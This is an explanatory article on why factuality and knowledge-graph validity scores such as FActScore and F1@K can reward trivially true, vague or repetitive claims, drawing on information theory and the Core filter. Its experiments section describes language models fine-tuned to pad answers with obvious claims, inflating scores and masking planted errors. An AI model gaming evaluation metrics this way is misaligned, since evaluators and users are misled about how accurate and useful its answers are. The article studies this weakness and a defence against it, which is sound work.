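# Why factuality and validity scores can reward trivially true outputs

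## What factuality and validity scores measure

A factuality score is an automated measure of how much of a text is correct. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, write long answers that mix true statements with invented ones, so a single verdict of right or wrong doesn't describe them well. Paying people to check every statement is slow and expensive. Most factuality scores therefore split an answer into small statements, check each one by machine and report the share that pass. Developers of knowledge graphs, which are databases that store facts in a form software can search, use validity scores in much the same way. A program checks each stored fact and reports the share it accepts.

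Factuality and validity scores measure little besides correctness. An answer made up of short, obvious or vague statements can pass every check and still be nearly useless to the person who asked. These scores are proxy metrics, meaning they stand in for a quality that people want but cannot easily measure. People want an answer they can trust and learn from, but the share of correct statements only helps show whether they can trust it.

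### Checking a biography claim by claim

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Core*, call the usual procedure decompose-then-verify. A program splits the text into claims, each small enough to be true or false by itself, and checks each claim against evidence. The text's factual precision is the share of its claims that pass this check.

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the steps with a language model's biography of the performer Ylona Garcia. The model wrote that Garcia had appeared in various TV shows, and named three. That sentence splits into eight claims, which human checkers compared with Wikipedia.

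| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Garcia has been on various TV shows | Supported |
| Garcia was on *ASAP* | Supported |
| The name *ASAP* is short for *All-Star Sunday Afternoon Party* | Supported |
| *ASAP* is a television programme | Supported |
| Garcia was on *Wansapanataym Presents* | Not supported |
| *Wansapanataym Presents* is a television programme | Irrelevant |
| Garcia was on *Maalaala Mo Kaya* | Not supported |
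| *Maalaala Mo Kaya* is a television programme | Irrelevant |

Four of the eight claims pass, so the sentence has a factual precision of 50%. The checkers marked two claims irrelevant because each elaborates on an appearance that Wikipedia does not support. Of the four that pass, two describe the programme *ASAP* and one is that Garcia has been on television. Only the fourth, that Garcia appeared in *ASAP*, is specific information about Garcia.

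In the automated version, a language model splits the text into claims one sentence at a time, using eight worked examples as a guide. For each claim, a search program picks the five best-matching passages from the subject's Wikipedia page. Another language model then uses those passages to label the claim true or false. A language model that grades another system's output is called an LLM (large language model) judge.

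*A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (Wanner, Ebner and colleagues, 2024) compares several methods of splitting text into claims, using the same set of machine-written biographies. Depending on the method, the average biography yielded between 20.0 and 42.3 claims that its own sentences supported. The precision scores also varied with the method, so two scores are comparable only if the same method was used for both.

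### FActScore

FActScore, the measure that Min and colleagues introduced, set the pattern for many later scores. For one response *y* and one trusted source, the definition is:

*f(y)* = (claims in *y* that the source supports) ÷ (all claims in *y*)

A model's FActScore is the average of *f(y)* over the prompts that the model answers. The definition assumes three things: nobody can reasonably dispute whether the source supports a claim, every claim is equally important, and the source does not contradict or repeat itself. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, makes the same assumptions. The score can reward trivial claims because of the second assumption, under which the claim that an astronaut was a person counts as much as the claim that the same astronaut flew on Apollo 11.

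In the first tests, Min and colleagues had three systems write biographies of 183 people and paid fact-checkers about $4 per biography to label every claim. InstructGPT scored 42.5% and ChatGPT 58.3%, while PerplexityAI, which could search the web, scored 71.5%. ChatGPT's figure covers only the 85.8% of prompts it answered. All three systems had lower precision later in a biography. Min and colleagues suggest this is because early sentences tend to state facts that appear often in training text, such as nationality and profession, and because later errors build on earlier ones. A model that stopped after the nationality and profession would presumably have scored better.

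To avoid the cost of human checking, the team also built an automatic estimator and reported an error rate below 2%, measured as the gap between the estimated and human scores for a whole system. No single version of the estimator stayed below 2% for every system. One version was off by 1.4 points for InstructGPT and 0.4 for ChatGPT, but by 9.9 for PerplexityAI. Another was off by 0.8 points for PerplexityAI but by 6.8 for ChatGPT. The gap can also be small even when many claims are misjudged, because wrong acceptances and wrong rejections cancel out.

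Researchers have since applied the design to other fields. *MedScore* (2025) uses it to score medical answers, with a splitter adapted to them, and finds that the score depends heavily on the verification method.

### Refusals and short answers

Any score of this kind needs a rule for handling refusals. FActScore leaves them out of the average, so a model that declines every hard prompt is not penalized and may score higher. Min and colleagues acknowledge this and that a model can also raise its score by making fewer claims. They recommend publishing the refusal rate and the average number of claims alongside the score.

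The *FActScore* software scores short answers more strictly than the published definition does. According to the project's PyPI page, it applies a length penalty by default to outputs with fewer than ten claims, or roughly two sentences. In a copy of the code on uithub, the program multiplies the score of such an output by exp(1 − 10/*n*), where *n* is the number of claims. An output with a single true claim scores about 0.01%, one with three true claims 9.7%, one with five 37% and one with eight 78%. Users can switch the penalty off, and the program also reports the score without it.

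The penalty depends only on the number of claims, so an output with ten claims avoids it entirely, whether those claims are obvious or specific. Repeated claims can count toward the ten, because the program deletes an exact repeat only when both copies come from the same sentence.

The software detects refusals automatically only if the user turns that feature on. Otherwise, a refusal goes through the splitter like any other text and is left out of the average only if the splitter finds no claims in it.

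### Triples, knowledge graphs and validity scores

A knowledge graph stores each fact as a triple, which consists of a head, a relation and a tail. Triples that share an entity join into a network. Four medical triples, all of which appear in the work of Belova, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *GraphMERT*, make a small graph:

- (diabetes, is_a, disease)
- (obesity, associated_with, diabetes)
- (non-alcoholic fatty liver disease, associated_with, obesity)
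- (non-alcoholic fatty liver disease, cause_of, fibrosis)

Software that starts from the liver disease can reach diabetes by way of obesity, a connection that no single triple contains.

A validity score is the share of a graph's triples that a judge accepts as well formed and true. Belova and colleagues applied a variant of FActScore to triples, and also had LLM judges answer "yes", "maybe" or "no" to each triple and counted the share of "yes". This check catches faults such as (diabetes, has_finding_site, urban area), which one model produced although the relation calls for a part of the body. But if a judge accepted all four triples in the small graph above, the graph would score 100%, and so would a graph with only the first triple.

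Validity scores also depend heavily on the judge. Belova and colleagues gave two judges the same large graph, which the language model Qwen3-32B had built. Qwen3-32B accepted 43.0% of the triples and rejected 31.4%. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted 66.0%, rejected 0.3%, and labeled nearly all the rest "maybe".

Some developers use judges to decide what goes into a graph. *Knowledge Graph-Driven Expert-Level Reasoning for Neuroscience* (2026) used two language models to examine each candidate triple and kept the triple only if both answered "yes". This process kept 6,157 triples and removed 1,843. Requiring both judges to agree gives some protection against one judge's mistakes, but it doesn't filter out obvious triples, which both judges should accept easily.

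### What a share of correct claims leaves out

Coverage, or factual recall, is the share of the facts an output should include that it actually includes. Min and colleagues show how coverage can differ from precision with a short biography of Mary I of England. The biography has high factual precision and explains how Mary lost her place in the line of succession, but not how she regained it and became queen. Coverage is harder to measure than precision because someone must decide what belongs in a good answer before anyone can count what is missing. Min and colleagues left measuring coverage to later work.

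A cheaper quantity is the detail level, the number of correct claims in an output whatever their importance. It can separate systems that precision cannot. On PyPI's list of results, one estimator gives GPT-4 a score of 73.1% and ChatGPT 71.6%, while the other puts ChatGPT slightly ahead. Yet GPT-4 wrote about 61 claims per biography and ChatGPT 37. By the first estimator that comes to roughly 44 correct claims against 26. The same page describes response rate and number of claims as indicating "factual recall", which is generous, since a count of claims does not reveal whether the important facts are among them. (F1@K, a later measure, combines precision with a count of correct claims.)

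Informativeness is how much an output tells a reader beyond what the reader already expected. Jiang and colleagues measure it for a single claim as surprise, −log *P*(claim | what is already expected). With base-2 logarithms, a claim with a 99% chance of being true carries about 0.01 bits of information, and a claim with a one-in-a-thousand chance carries about 10. A trivially true claim, such as "Diabetes is a disease" for almost any reader, is correct but scores near zero because the reader already expected it to be true. What counts as trivial depends on the reader, so a measure of informativeness has to assume a particular reader.

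An output can keep its precision high and say little in four ways, which call for different remedies.

- It can make obvious claims. Jiang and colleagues give the example "Biden is a human", which is correct and which nobody who asks for a biography of Joe Biden needs to read.
- It can repeat itself. In the same example, a biography that makes this one claim ten times gets a perfect score. Paraphrases do the same work, and are harder for a program to find than exact copies.
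- It can stay coarse, giving a less specific answer than the question deserves. "Michael Collins was a pilot" is true, but so is "Michael Collins was the Command Module Pilot for Apollo 11 in 1969". The coarse version is not trivial, since most people are not pilots. It is merely less than the reader could have had. Splitters add to the problem by producing coarse claims from specific ones. In one of the worked examples that Min and colleagues gave their splitter, the Apollo 11 statement becomes three overlapping claims, first with the role alone, then with the mission, then with the year. If the year were wrong, two of the three would still count as correct.
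- It can make correct claims that do not address the question. When Min and colleagues requested a biography of John Estes, one system described the actor William Estes. About a quarter of PerplexityAI's biographies contained sentences that were off the subject in this way, because the system often copied search results whether or not they fitted.

Human checkers in the FActScore study could mark a claim irrelevant, and such claims counted against the score. The automatic version has no such label and classifies each claim only as true or false, using passages from the subject's Wikipedia page. Claims about the wrong person often fail because the page doesn't support them. A correct claim about the right person passes, even if the user had asked about something else.

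One output can have higher factual precision than another and still be less useful. Suppose two systems each write a biography of Michael Collins. The first claims only that Collins was a person, was born, and did something for a living. All three claims are true, so its factual precision is 100%. The second makes twenty specific claims, including a date of birth, a career as a test pilot, selection by NASA in 1963 and the flight on Apollo 11. Sixteen are true, so its precision is 80%.

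A reader of the first answer learns nothing, while a reader of the second learns sixteen facts about Collins's life but also picks up four errors, with no sign of which claims are wrong. If a thorough biography would contain forty facts, including all sixteen of these, the second answer covers 40% of them and the first covers none. FActScore's default length penalty would cut the first answer's score to 9.7%, but adding seven more obvious claims would bring it back to 100%.

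Which answer is better depends on the use. In a list of drug doses, four errors in twenty might be worse than no answer. Someone who wants to know who Collins was would probably prefer the answer with sixteen correct facts, and check the claims that mattered. Factual precision ranks the first answer higher in both cases.

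## Why scoring truth alone favours claims that say little

The three-claim biography of Collins scored higher than the twenty-claim one because its claims were very unlikely to be false. This result follows from an elementary rule of probability, so it isn't specific to Collins, and it holds even if the fact-checker never makes a mistake.

### Weaker claims are safer

One claim entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. For example, "Michael Collins was the Command Module Pilot for Apollo 11" entails "Michael Collins was a pilot". The shorter claim is true in every situation where the longer one is, and also in others, such as if Collins had spent his career flying airliners, so it is at least as probable. In general, if *A* entails *B*, then *P(B)* ≥ *P(A)*.

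Weakening a claim means replacing it with one that follows from it. A writer can do this by dropping a detail or by adding an alternative, as in "born in 1930 or 1931". The weaker claim is always at least as likely to be true as the original, and usually more likely.

The expected factual precision of an answer is the average of its claims' probabilities of being true. Replacing a claim with a weaker one can raise that average but never lower it. A writer can guarantee a perfect score with claims that cannot be false, such as "Collins either was or was not a pilot".

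Writers gain more from being vague when they are less sure of the details. Writing "pilot" instead of naming the mission gains nothing for someone with NASA's records open, but a writer who gives the mission a 70% chance of being right and "pilot" a 99% chance raises the expected score on that claim by 29 percentage points. An unsure writer probably should say less, so this is not entirely a fault. But precision does not penalise omissions, so a writer who is sure of the mission can also leave it out without lowering the score.

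### Measuring how much a claim rules out

Penalising vagueness requires a measure of how much information a claim carries. *An Outline of a Theory of Semantic Information* (Carnap and Bar-Hillel, 1952) bases such measures on the idea that a claim carries information by ruling out possibilities. Its running example is a census of three people, *a*, *b* and *c*, which records only whether each is male or female and young or old. Each person fits one of four descriptions, so the census has 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible results. "*a* is female" is true in 32 of them and rules out the other 32.

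For a claim *h* with probability *p(h)* before any evidence comes in, the two measures are:

- cont(*h*) = 1 − *p(h)*
- inf(*h*) = −log₂ *p(h)*, in bits

If all 64 results are equally probable, the measures give these values:

| Claim | Results in which it is true | cont | inf (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* is male or *a* is not male | 64 | 0 | 0 |
| The result is not this one particular result | 63 | 0.016 | 0.023 |
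| *a* is female | 32 | 0.5 | 1 |
| *a* is a young male and *b* a young female | 4 | 0.938 | 4 |
| A full description of all three people | 1 | 0.984 | 6 |
| *a* is male and *a* is not male | 0 | 1 | infinite |

Suppose the writer knows no more than the reader, so they agree on each claim's probability, *p*. Expected precision is then the average of *p*. By the formula for cont, average content is 1 minus that average, so any gain in expected precision lowers average content by the same amount.

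A writer who has looked things up can be nearly certain of a claim that the reader would have thought unlikely. Such claims are the ones worth reading, but they add no more to a precision score than claims everybody already accepted.

If a reader learns several independent facts, each of which had even odds, cont assigns 1/2 to the first, 1/4 to the second and 1/8 to the third, while inf assigns one bit to each. Carnap and Bar-Hillel found the halving implausible and introduced inf for that reason. Inf also seems better for scoring long answers, since an independent fact is equally informative wherever it appears.

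Adding up inf claim by claim can still give the wrong total. Carnap and Bar-Hillel describe an object that could be any of 64 kinds, all equally likely. Two claims each narrow the choice to 32 kinds, but only one kind is in both sets. Each claim carries one bit, yet together they identify the object exactly, which takes six bits. A program that graded the claims separately would count only two.

For a reader who already knows *e*, inf is −log₂ *P*(*h* | *e*), the surprise that Jiang and colleagues compute. It is zero whenever *e* entails *h*, so repeating or paraphrasing a known claim adds nothing. The theory assumes an ideal reader who sees every logical consequence at once, so "17 × 19 = 323" also carries no information, though Carnap and Bar-Hillel acknowledge that an actual person might learn a good deal from it.

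### Why content alone also fails

The philosopher of science Karl Popper rejected the idea that the more probable of two theories is the better one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he held that the more content a theory has, the less probable it is, and that theories with high content are valuable in science because they predict more and are easier to test. He was interested in improbable theories only if they also came close to the truth.

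The last row of the census table shows why that condition is necessary. A contradiction is false in all 64 results, so it rules out every one and has the highest possible value on both measures. Carnap and Bar-Hillel accept this, remarking that a self-contradictory sentence is "too informative to be true". Their measures concern how much a sentence asserts, whether or not it is true. A score based on content alone would be worse than precision, because an invented birth date, exact to the minute, would score higher than the correct year.

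Popper tried to define closeness to the truth by comparing what follows from each theory. One theory is closer than another if it has more true consequences and no additional false ones, or fewer false ones and no loss of true ones. In 1974 David Miller and Pavel Tichý independently showed that this definition cannot rank false theories. Suppose a false theory has a true consequence *t* that a weaker rival lacks. Because the stronger theory is false, it also has some false consequence *f*. The statement "*f* and *t*" is then false, and it follows from the stronger theory but not from the weaker one. The stronger theory therefore has an additional false consequence, so it does not count as closer to the truth.

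Long machine-written answers nearly always contain some errors, so they are in the same position as Popper's false theories. Ranking them requires deciding how much risk of error a given amount of content is worth.

### Levi's trade between truth and content

The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed such a trade in *Gambling with Truth* (1967), which treats accepting a belief as a decision under risk. An inquirer starts with a question and a list of *n* possible answers, exactly one of which is true. The inquirer can accept a single answer or several joined by "or". Joining all of them amounts to suspending judgment. In the version that Olsson (2006), in *Potential Answers*, sets out, the expected value of accepting *A* is:

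*V(A)* = *Q(A)* − *q* × *M(A)*

Here *Q(A)* is the probability of *A* given the evidence, and *q*, a number between 0 and 1, is the inquirer's boldness. *M(A)* measures how vague *A* is, which in the simplest case is the fraction of the *n* answers that *A* leaves open. Vaguer answers lose more value, but a true answer is always worth more than a false one, however specific the false one is.

Olsson's example is a liquid that will turn red, white or blue after a chemical reaction. Given the evidence, the probability is 0.90 for red, 0.09 for white and 0.01 for blue. The best value in each of the table's last three columns is in bold.

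| Accepted answer | *Q* | *M* | *q* = 0 | *q* = 0.2 | *q* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.90 | 1/3 | 0.90 | 0.83 | **0.80** |
| Red or white | 0.99 | 2/3 | 0.99 | **0.86** | 0.79 |
| Red, white or blue | 1.00 | 1 | **1.00** | 0.80 | 0.70 |

When *q* = 0, only truth counts, as in factual precision, so the best answer is the one that rules nothing out. An inquirer with this setting never goes beyond what is already certain, however strong the evidence. With *q* at 0.2, the inquirer excludes blue, and at 0.3 the inquirer commits to red.

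Seidenfeld gives a shortcut to the same choices in *A retrospective on Isaac Levi*. The inquirer rejects every answer whose probability is below *q*/*n* and accepts the rest, joined by "or". With *q* = 0.3, the cutoff is 0.1, which removes white and blue. With *q* = 0.2, it is about 0.067, which removes only blue.

Under Levi's formula, a contradiction has a value of 0 and suspending judgment has a value of 1 − *q*, so a contradiction is never the better choice when *q* is at most 1. "The liquid is wet" is true whatever the color, but it leaves all three answers open, so it is worth no more than suspending judgment.

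Mapping Ignorance's *The Grand Bazaar of Wisdom (3)* (2014) gives a version that replaces *M* with a claim's probability before the evidence. If the evidence raises an obvious claim's probability from 99% to 100% and a specific claim's from 0.1% to 95%, the obvious claim scores higher on truth alone, at 1.00 to 0.95. The specific claim scores higher once *q*, the weight on content, exceeds about 0.05, so even a small weight reverses the order. The theory doesn't fix *q*, and a list of drug doses would call for a lower value than a search for research ideas.

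One objection to rules of this kind uses a fair lottery with a million tickets and one winner. Any given ticket will almost certainly lose, so if the inquirer asks about each ticket separately whether it will win or lose, following the rule means answering "lose" every time. Accepting all million answers means believing that no ticket will win, which the inquirer knows is false.

In Levi's reply, as presented in *Levi and the Lottery* (Olsson, 2006), an answer is acceptable only relative to a question. If the question is which ticket will win, the inquirer rejects a ticket only if its probability is below *q*/*n*, where *q* is at most 1. Each ticket has a probability of exactly 1/*n*, so the inquirer rejects none of them and suspends judgment. If the inquirer instead asks about each ticket separately, those are a million different questions, and the inquirer must accept the answers one at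 a time, recalculating after each. Under a simple rule that requires 99% probability, this stops when 99 tickets remain, because the chance that the next one loses is 98/99, just under 99%.

Olsson thinks the reply works, but grants that the ban on combining answers is less obviously harmless than tying each answer to a question. Decompose-then-verify scores have no such ban. An answer listing every ticket as a loser would have a factual precision of 99.9999%, although its claims could not all be true.

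### When an extra claim raises precision

Levi's formula covers one answer to one question. The writer of a long answer repeatedly faces a different choice, which is whether to add another claim. Suppose the answer so far has *T* claims, of which *S* are true, so that its precision is *S*/*T*. A new claim has probability *p* of being true. The expected precision after adding it is:

(*S* + *p*) ÷ (*T* + 1)

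This exceeds *S*/*T* when *T*(*S* + *p*) > *S*(*T* + 1), which simplifies to *p* > *S*/*T*. A new claim therefore raises the answer's expected precision only if its probability of being true is higher than the current precision.

The longer Collins biography has a precision of 80%. Adding a specific claim with a 75% chance of being true would lower its expected score, even though that claim may be the one the reader wanted. An obvious claim with a 99% chance would raise it. Once an answer reaches 100%, adding any claim that is less than certain lowers the expected score.

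By the same inequality, precision favours short answers as well as vague ones. Removing a claim that is less likely to be true than the average claim in the answer raises expected precision, and a writer who keeps removing such claims ends up with only the most certain ones.

### What F1@K changes

F1@K, which Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, gives credit for length. *HalluLens* (2025) describes it as the harmonic mean of factual precision and a recall based on the length that people prefer, where *K* is that length counted in correct claims. An answer with *S* correct claims has a recall of *S*/*K* if *S* is less than *K*, and any *K* or more correct claims give a recall of 1.

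With precision *P* = *S*/*T* and recall *R*, the score is 2*PR* ÷ (*P* + *R*). When *S* is at most *K*, substituting *S*/*T* and *S*/*K* gives:

F1@K = 2*S* ÷ (*T* + *K*)

While *S* is below *K*, adding a claim changes the expected score to 2(*S* + *p*) ÷ (*T* + 1 + *K*). This is an increase when *p* exceeds *S* ÷ (*T* + *K*), which is half the current score. Since no score exceeds 1, this threshold is never above 50%, so adding any claim that is more likely true than false raises the expected score.

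When *K* is 20, an answer with ten specific claims, seven of them true, scores 14/30, or 0.467. A new claim needs only a 23% chance of being true to raise the expected score, compared with 70% if the score were precision alone. This removes the reward for stopping early, but it also encourages guessing. Adding a claim with only a 40% chance of being true would raise the expected score to 0.477.

Once the answer has *K* correct claims, recall stays at 1 and the score becomes 2*P* ÷ (1 + *P*), which depends only on precision. A new claim then again raises the expected score only if its probability of being correct is above roughly the current precision.

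The table compares several answers with *K* = 20.

| Answer | True claims | Precision | Recall | F1@20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 obvious claims | 3 of 3 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| 10 specific claims | 7 of 10 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.47 |
| 20 specific claims | 14 of 20 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 10 specific and 10 obvious claims | 17 of 20 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 20 obvious claims | 20 of 20 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

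F1@20 ranks the two Collins biographies as most readers would, giving the shorter one 0.26 and the longer one 0.80. Counting correct claims stops a system from scoring well by being brief, but the system can still score well with trivial claims. Adding seventeen obvious claims to the shorter biography would raise its score to 1.00.

A claim is worth adding only if its probability of being true exceeds half the current score. If several claims are available, the most probable one is the best to add because it makes (*S* + *p*) largest. A specific claim can never be more probable than a weaker version of itself, because it entails the weaker version. In an answer with twenty specific claims, each with a 70% chance of being true, replacing one with a certain claim raises the expected score by 0.015. Replacing all twenty raises it from 0.70 to 1.00.

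A larger *K* doesn't help, because a writer can produce any number of obvious claims. Weighting each claim by its surprise before counting it would help. Twenty independent claims, each with a 99% chance of being true, carry about 0.3 bits of information in total, less than the 1 bit from a single claim with even odds.

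## Experiments that add obvious claims to raise a score

If obvious claims are the least likely to be false, a language model should be able to raise its factual precision by adding them, without any more knowledge of its subject. Jiang and colleagues tested this on several scores, then built a filter, also called Core, to remove the advantage.

The team's opening example is a biography of the French footballer Adil Rami. An ordinary request produced a text about his position, style of play, time at AC Milan and charity work, which scored 81.5%. The team then asked for something "tautological, obviously true and easily verifiable" about him, repeated in different words. The reply was that Rami is a professional football player, is part of a football squad and is a player in a football league, and it scored 100%.

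### Models that learned to write obvious biographies

The example of one footballer shows only that the trick can work. To measure how well it works, the team selected 1,024 people from Wikidata, a public database of facts. They sampled evenly across the 16 combinations of four levels of fame and four groups of world regions, and set aside 112 people for testing.

They then wrote sample answers about five people in two styles. The obvious style uses statements such as "Adil Rami has life" and "Song Kang won't live forever". The repetitive style takes one easy fact, such as the actor Kalki Koechlin's Indian nationality, and restates it about twenty times. Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, imitated the samples to produce training texts about the people in the dataset. The team used these texts to fine-tune Mistral and GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019. After this training, the models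 produced obvious or repetitive text in response to an ordinary request for a biography.

The table gives factual precision without Core. The SAFE score checks claims against web search results instead of Wikipedia, and VeriScore extracts only claims it classifies as verifiable.

| Subject and score | Mistral, ordinary | Mistral, obvious | Mistral, repetitive | GPT-2, obvious | GPT-2, repetitive |
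|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, FActScore | 54.0% | 83.0% | 78.0% | 82.2% | 35.4% |
| Biographies, FActScore with finer splitting | 53.9% | 75.9% | 78.1% | 78.1% | 40.5% |
| Biographies, SAFE | 61.7% | 84.8% | 80.6% | 70.3% | 36.0% |
| Culture and entertainment, FActScore | 81.5% | 88.7% | 87.9% | 87.1% | 72.7% |
| Geography, FActScore | 79.9% | 86.7% | 84.9% | 75.8% | 80.7% |
| Medicine, SAFE | 83.4% | 83.6% | 87.3% | 49.5% | 39.5% |
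| Geography, VeriScore | 78.7% | 67.4% | 78.9% | – | – |

On biographies, GPT-2's text with obvious claims scored 28 points higher on FActScore than Mistral's ordinary text, although GPT-2 has learned far less about the people described. Repetition worked less well for GPT-2, probably because repeating a claim raises the score only if the claim is correct.

The gains are much smaller where ordinary answers already score well, as the inequality for adding a claim predicts. In medicine, adding obvious text raised Mistral's score by only 0.2 points.

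Text this obvious should score close to 100%. It probably falls short because the judge, again Mistral, checks for support in a source, and few Wikipedia pages mention that their subject can breathe. A better judge would presumably accept more of these claims, so adding them would raise the score further.

Unlike the other metrics, VeriScore gave obvious text a score 11 points below ordinary text even without Core, though Jiang and colleagues describe its results as following a similar trend. A splitter that skips unverifiable statements may therefore remove much of the reward for stating the obvious. It did not help against repetitive text, which scored about the same as ordinary text.

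The first version of the study, from July 2024, covers only biographies. The version published in July 2025 repeats the biography scores unchanged and adds the VeriScore test, a small check by a human reader, and the other three subjects.

### Covering errors with padding

Another experiment shows that padding can hide mistakes. The team took the claims FActScore had accepted from Mistral's ordinary biographies and used GPT-3.5 to make each one false with 50% probability. GPT-4o merged the results into readable summaries. The team then appended sentences from the models trained to write obvious or repetitive text.

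| Text | FActScore, obvious padding | FActScore, repetitive padding | With Core, obvious padding | With Core, repetitive padding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original biography | 54.0% | 54.0% | 49.6% | 49.6% |
| Version with added errors | 47.7% | 47.7% | 41.0% | 41.0% |
| Plus 2 sentences | 50.4% | 50.3% | 41.5% | 42.1% |
| Plus 6 sentences | 54.2% | 53.8% | 42.1% | 42.7% |
| Plus 10 sentences | 57.0% | 56.2% | 42.2% | 43.0% |

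Adding six obvious sentences to the corrupted biographies raised their scores just above those of the originals, even though every planted error was still there. With Core, the scores rose by at most two points and stayed below those of the originals.

For culture and entertainment, where the original texts scored 81.5%, the same recovery required adding about fifty obvious sentences. A reader would surely notice that much padding, but it might go undetected on an automated leaderboard.

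### How Core chooses which claims to check

Core sits between the two steps of decompose-then-verify. It takes the claims that a splitter has produced and decides which of them deserve checking.

1. The user lists claims that hold for practically anything in the domain. The list for biographies has nine, including "is a person", "breathes", "exists", "is famous" and "somebody knows" the subject. A language model can also write the list.
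2. Each claim *c* receives a weight of −log *P*(*c* | list), its surprise to a reader who knows only what is on the list.
3. An entailment model, which judges whether one sentence follows from another, finds every pair of claims in which one entails the other. Core may keep only one claim from each such pair.
4. Core picks the set of claims with the largest total weight that obeys this rule. A minimum share of the set must also follow from the sentences they came from, because splitters sometimes invent things.
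5. The judge checks only the chosen claims, and the score is the share that pass.

Step 4 is an integer programming problem, meaning an optimization in which the unknowns must be whole numbers. Let *x*ᵢ be 1 if Core keeps claim *i* and 0 if it drops it, and let *w*ᵢ be the claim's weight. Leaving aside the minimum share, the problem is:

maximize Σ *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ, subject to *x*ᵢ + *x*ⱼ ≤ 1 whenever claim *i* entails claim *j* or the reverse

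To get the probabilities in step 2, Jiang and colleagues trained a model to estimate how likely one sentence is given another. Counting how often words appear together would not work, because people seldom write down what everybody knows. The model compares the claim with each item on the list separately, and Core uses the highest probability.

Even a very obvious claim has a weight slightly above zero, so the optimization would keep it if nothing conflicted with it. Core therefore subtracts a small constant, ε, from every weight, which makes the weights of the most obvious claims negative. A second model is supposed to identify claims that follow outright from the list and give them negative weights too. The formula printed for this step does the opposite, leaving those claims' weights nearly unchanged and making all others negative. This is presumably a misprint, since the reported results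 would make little sense if the software worked that way.

Suppose an answer about Michael Collins contains three true claims and one false one, that Collins commanded Apollo 11 (Neil Armstrong did). With invented probabilities, base-2 logarithms and ε = 0.01, Core would treat them like this:

| Claim | True? | *P*(claim \| list) | Weight before ε | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collins is a human | Yes | 0.999 | 0.001 | No, negative after ε |
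| Collins was born in Italy | Yes | 1 in 100 | 6.6 | No, the next claim entails it |
| Collins was born in Rome, Italy | Yes | 1 in 1,000 | 10.0 | Yes |
| Collins commanded Apollo 11 | No | 1 in 1,000,000 | 19.9 | Yes |

Ordinary factual precision is 3 out of 4, or 75%. Core checks only the last two claims and gives 50%. If the writer added twenty more claims as obvious as the first, ordinary precision would rise to 23 out of 24, or 96%, while the Core score would stay at 50%.

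The weights also discourage hedging by listing alternatives. A system that does not know how a coin landed might assert both heads and tails. If the two claims are checked separately, one is true and the score is 50%. If the splitter also outputs the combined claim "heads and tails", Core keeps that claim instead because it is so improbable, and the score is 0. This works only if the splitter outputs the combined claim. If it outputs only the two halves, Core keeps both because neither entails the other.

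### Scores with Core

| Subject and score | Mistral, ordinary | Mistral, obvious | Mistral, repetitive | GPT-2, obvious | GPT-2, repetitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, FActScore | 49.6% | 36.2% | 21.9% | 0.68% | 5.35% |
| Biographies, FActScore with finer splitting | 48.3% | 43.6% | 26.0% | 2.16% | 7.32% |
| Biographies, SAFE | 61.3% | 29.6% | 14.5% | 0.35% | 4.37% |
| Culture and entertainment, FActScore | 79.7% | 40.4% | 26.4% | 3.41% | 1.00% |
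| Geography, FActScore | 78.3% | 53.7% | 32.7% | 1.68% | 1.22% |
| Medicine, SAFE | 71.3% | 4.23% | 1.76% | 0.0% | 0.07% |
| Geography, VeriScore | 76.9% | 5.1% | 12.7% | – | – |

With the filter, ordinary text ranks first in every row. Its scores fall by less than six points, except in medicine, where they fall by 12. That is a good result for a filter that can be added to an existing score without changing the judge.

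GPT-2's obvious biographies scored 82.2% on FActScore but 0.68% with Core, although the claims were the same. Core presumably removed nearly all of them and scored an empty set as zero. A low score with Core can therefore mean either that a text is wrong or that it contains almost nothing worth checking.

### Weaknesses in Core

Core uses the weights only to choose claims, then counts every chosen claim equally. In the Collins example, "Collins attended school" might have a probability of 0.97 given the list, for a weight of 0.04. That exceeds ε, so Core would keep the claim unless it conflicted with a heavier one. Adding ten unrelated claims of this kind would raise the answer's score from 50% to 92%. To do this, the writer must find obvious claims that are missing from the list and do not entail one another, which is harder than repeating "is a human" but not very hard.

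Jiang and colleagues explain the method with an example that has a mild case of this problem. A text about Rami splits into nine claims, of which only "is a center-forward" is false. Core keeps that claim and the three true claims that Rami is a professional, a football player and a member of a football squad. The score drops from about 90% to 75%, but a reader would probably say that the text contains one true fact and one error.

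The list is partly arbitrary. The nine items for biographies include "is famous" and "is a star", which are not true of most people, even most with a Wikipedia page. Taking them as given makes it less surprising that someone won an award or appeared on television, so those claims get less weight. The list doesn't cover having parents, a job or an education. A user can write a better list, but users with different lists might report scores that can't be compared.

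Core also relies on its entailment model to recognize paraphrases. Swapping in two other models made little difference, with correlations of 0.98 to 0.99 between the resulting scores. This offers some reassurance, but the comparison used Mistral's ordinary biographies, not text written to fool the filter, and the three models shared much of their training data.

Surprise is also different from importance. The name of Collins's childhood dog would greatly surprise a reader who knew only that Collins was a person, so Core would keep it and count it as much as the flight to the Moon. Jiang and colleagues allow users to substitute their own weights, and their experiments include a check that gives irrelevant sentences zero weight. But as long as the final score is the unweighted share of kept claims that are correct, giving important claims higher weights affects only which of several competing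 claims Core keeps. An answer with only one surprising, correct and unimportant claim would still score 100%, because Core does not measure coverage.

Selecting surprising claims makes the score stricter in one respect. If the statement about Collins and Apollo 11 has the wrong year, Core will usually keep only the claim that includes the year, because it is the most specific. The writer then can't earn two passes from one flawed statement, but also gets no credit for naming the right mission.

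There is less evidence about ordinary text than about deliberate padding. One annotator rated 40 normal Mistral outputs. Core removed a small share of the claims from 20 of them and a large share from the other 20. Average triviality was 1.50 in the first group and 1.70 in the second, and average repetitiveness was 2.80 and 2.85. The study describes this as a good correlation, but with only 20 texts in each group, the 0.05 difference in repetitiveness equals one extra point on one text.

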